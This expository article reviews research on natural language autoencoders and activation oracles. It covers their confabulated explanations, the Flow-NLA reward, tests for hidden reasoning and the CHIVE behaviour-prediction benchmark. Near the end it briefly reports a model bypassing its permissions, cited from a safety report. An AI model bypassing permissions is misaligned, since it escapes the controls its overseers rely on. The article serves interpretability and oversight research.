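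The tests covered the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted 93% of the time for Qwen, 83% for the smaller Gemma, and 76% for each of the two largest models. Yet DeepSeek correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

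One example suggests how both results are possible. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the explanation, his real name is Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the explanation is clearly about a person's real name, and two of the surnames sound like "Grizzell".

A reader who knew only the topic could do well on many of these questions, so the researchers paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without an explanation, DeepSeek could only guess, giving the correct answer a probability of 50%. Late in training, the right explanation typically raised that probability to between 68% and 82%. The explanations therefore carry some information beyond the topic, even though most of their claims are unsupported.

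### Whether training increases confabulation

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same while the writing got worse.

The index explains part of the disagreement, since both groups saw the writing decline. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, taken separately, also rose by up to 11 percentage points. The groups also used different judges. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5, while Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek, which counted every unsupported addition against an explanation.

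In a third comparison, Zhang and Turner also found a decline, using a different judge that skipped claims the text couldn't settle. The share of the normally trained autoencoder's claims that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The choice of judge and the treatment of unsupported additions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Differences between the models may matter more. The increases appeared in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic studied Claude models. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 were also much better overall, with 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about details being true. The smaller models' explanations were limited to 150 tokens, compared with about 500 for Claude, and the shorter limit may favor dense hints over accurate sentences. Nobody has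 yet separated these factors by applying one judge to all the autoencoders throughout training.

### Information that reconstruction can't reward

Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the training objective, which is that an explanation can rule out many possible activations without earning any reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be one of four directions:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

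Suppose the reconstructor guesses (1, 0) without an explanation. Its squared error is 0 if the guess is right, 4 if the activation points the opposite way, and 2 for each of the other two activations, so the average is 2. If an explanation correctly reports that the activation is horizontal, only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain, and the average error of the same guess is still (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. No other guess of length 1 has a lower average error in either case.

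In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit an explanation, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

In the example, the explanation halves the number of possibilities, but this does not affect the reward because the average, μ, is zero with or without the explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6. From the copy alone, the probability of (1, 0) is about 51% and that of (0, 1) about 44%, so the best estimate lies between them. The explanation "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and raises the probability of (1, 0) to more than 95%. The denoising error falls, so the verbalizer is rewarded for a true and informative statement.

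The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. "Standard" is the usual method as retrained by Lek and colleagues.

| Target model | Released by Anthropic | Standard | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's accuracy on questions about the text stayed within a point of the standard method's. On the harder task of predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly better than the standard method for Gemma but worse for Qwen and Apertus.

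This is a real improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward does not penalize falsehoods either. The four-direction example explains why it can reward more information, but not why it should lead to fewer invented claims. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, whereas the standard method uses the current weights. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the objective.

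### Looking for hidden reasoning

In July 2026, researchers tested whether the explanations reveal what the target is computing, which checking claims against the input doesn't show. They gave the target about 900 competition mathematics problems and required it to answer without writing any steps. The autoencoder explained the target's activation just before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the explanations for signs of a method, intermediate values and a coherent line of reasoning.

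The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B revealed very little. Those for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did better, and their results were similar. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. In these cases, its autoencoder's explanations mentioned the answer 84% of the time, usually among several other numbers, but clearly favored it only 42% of the time. About 16% of these explanations contained something like a chain of reasoning, compared with only one explanation for the 78 wrong answers.

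Even the better examples might have been invented from the problem. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the problem and asked it to write explanations in the autoencoder's style. A single imitation usually led to a worse reconstruction of the activation than the real explanation did, but the best of ten was as good. Choosing the best of ten requires the activation, but the choice conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about it, roughly one decimal digit.

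The reconstructions were also too rough to capture small differences. When the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem, the average activation across the variants was closer to each true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was, for all three models.

One explanation seemed to show why Gemma made a mistake. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes). The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers. When the researchers removed that mention and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations, Gemma answered 6.

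A control considerably weakens this result. Across 65 promising problems, steering with the edited explanation corrected 11 answers, and steering with the vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct the answer. Anyone who uses an edited explanation to test what a state does, as Šekrst and Geld suggest, therefore needs to compare it with edits from unrelated cases.

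The researchers also tested an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations for the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen got the answer badly wrong, which suggests that the oracle recovered the problem and solved it itself. Given activations from later positions only, it sometimes solved a different problem, such as how to divide 32 people when the question was about dividing 128 students into teams of at most eight.

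These tests don't show that the models' activations contained clear reasoning for the tools to find. The models may have guessed on many problems, or settled on an answer only in later layers. But the oracle's fluent solutions are misleading whatever the target was doing, because they look the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Predicting what the model will do

A good explanation of a behavior should help someone predict when the behavior will change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test autoencoders on ordinary behavior. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising model responses, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the response still occurs.

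Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behavior. In some conditions, it could also make up to five queries to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

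None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. The team includes developers of both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the result.

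Opus used the tools' outputs. For example, an autoencoder's explanation that Gemma was probably generating a number "between min and max" helped Opus predict the effect of renaming the parameters. But other outputs missed the cause or were misleading, and the gains and losses canceled out. The explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which Opus could already see in the transcript. They explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the explanations identified what was present without explaining its effect.

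Earlier tests found these tools useful for models with artificial secrets or quirks. In the Taboo models, the secret word is absent from the prompt, so it stands out when a tool reports it, whereas the causes in CHIVE are in the prompt for anyone to read. A tool could still be valuable for revealing concepts that leave no trace in the transcript, but CHIVE doesn't measure this ability. Anyone who can run the target model could also test an edit directly, so CHIVE's questions are only a substitute for cases where no such check exists.

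On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the company's safety reports. In one report, Anthropic concluded from such tools that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention supports them.

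They also returned to four case studies from the original autoencoder paper, including the English prompts that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. Given only a description of the behavior, Opus could guess the cause in every case, including the badly translated training data behind the Russian answers. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, and an investigator would still have had to decide which guess to check first. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future reports show what the tools add by separating what only the tools revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript.
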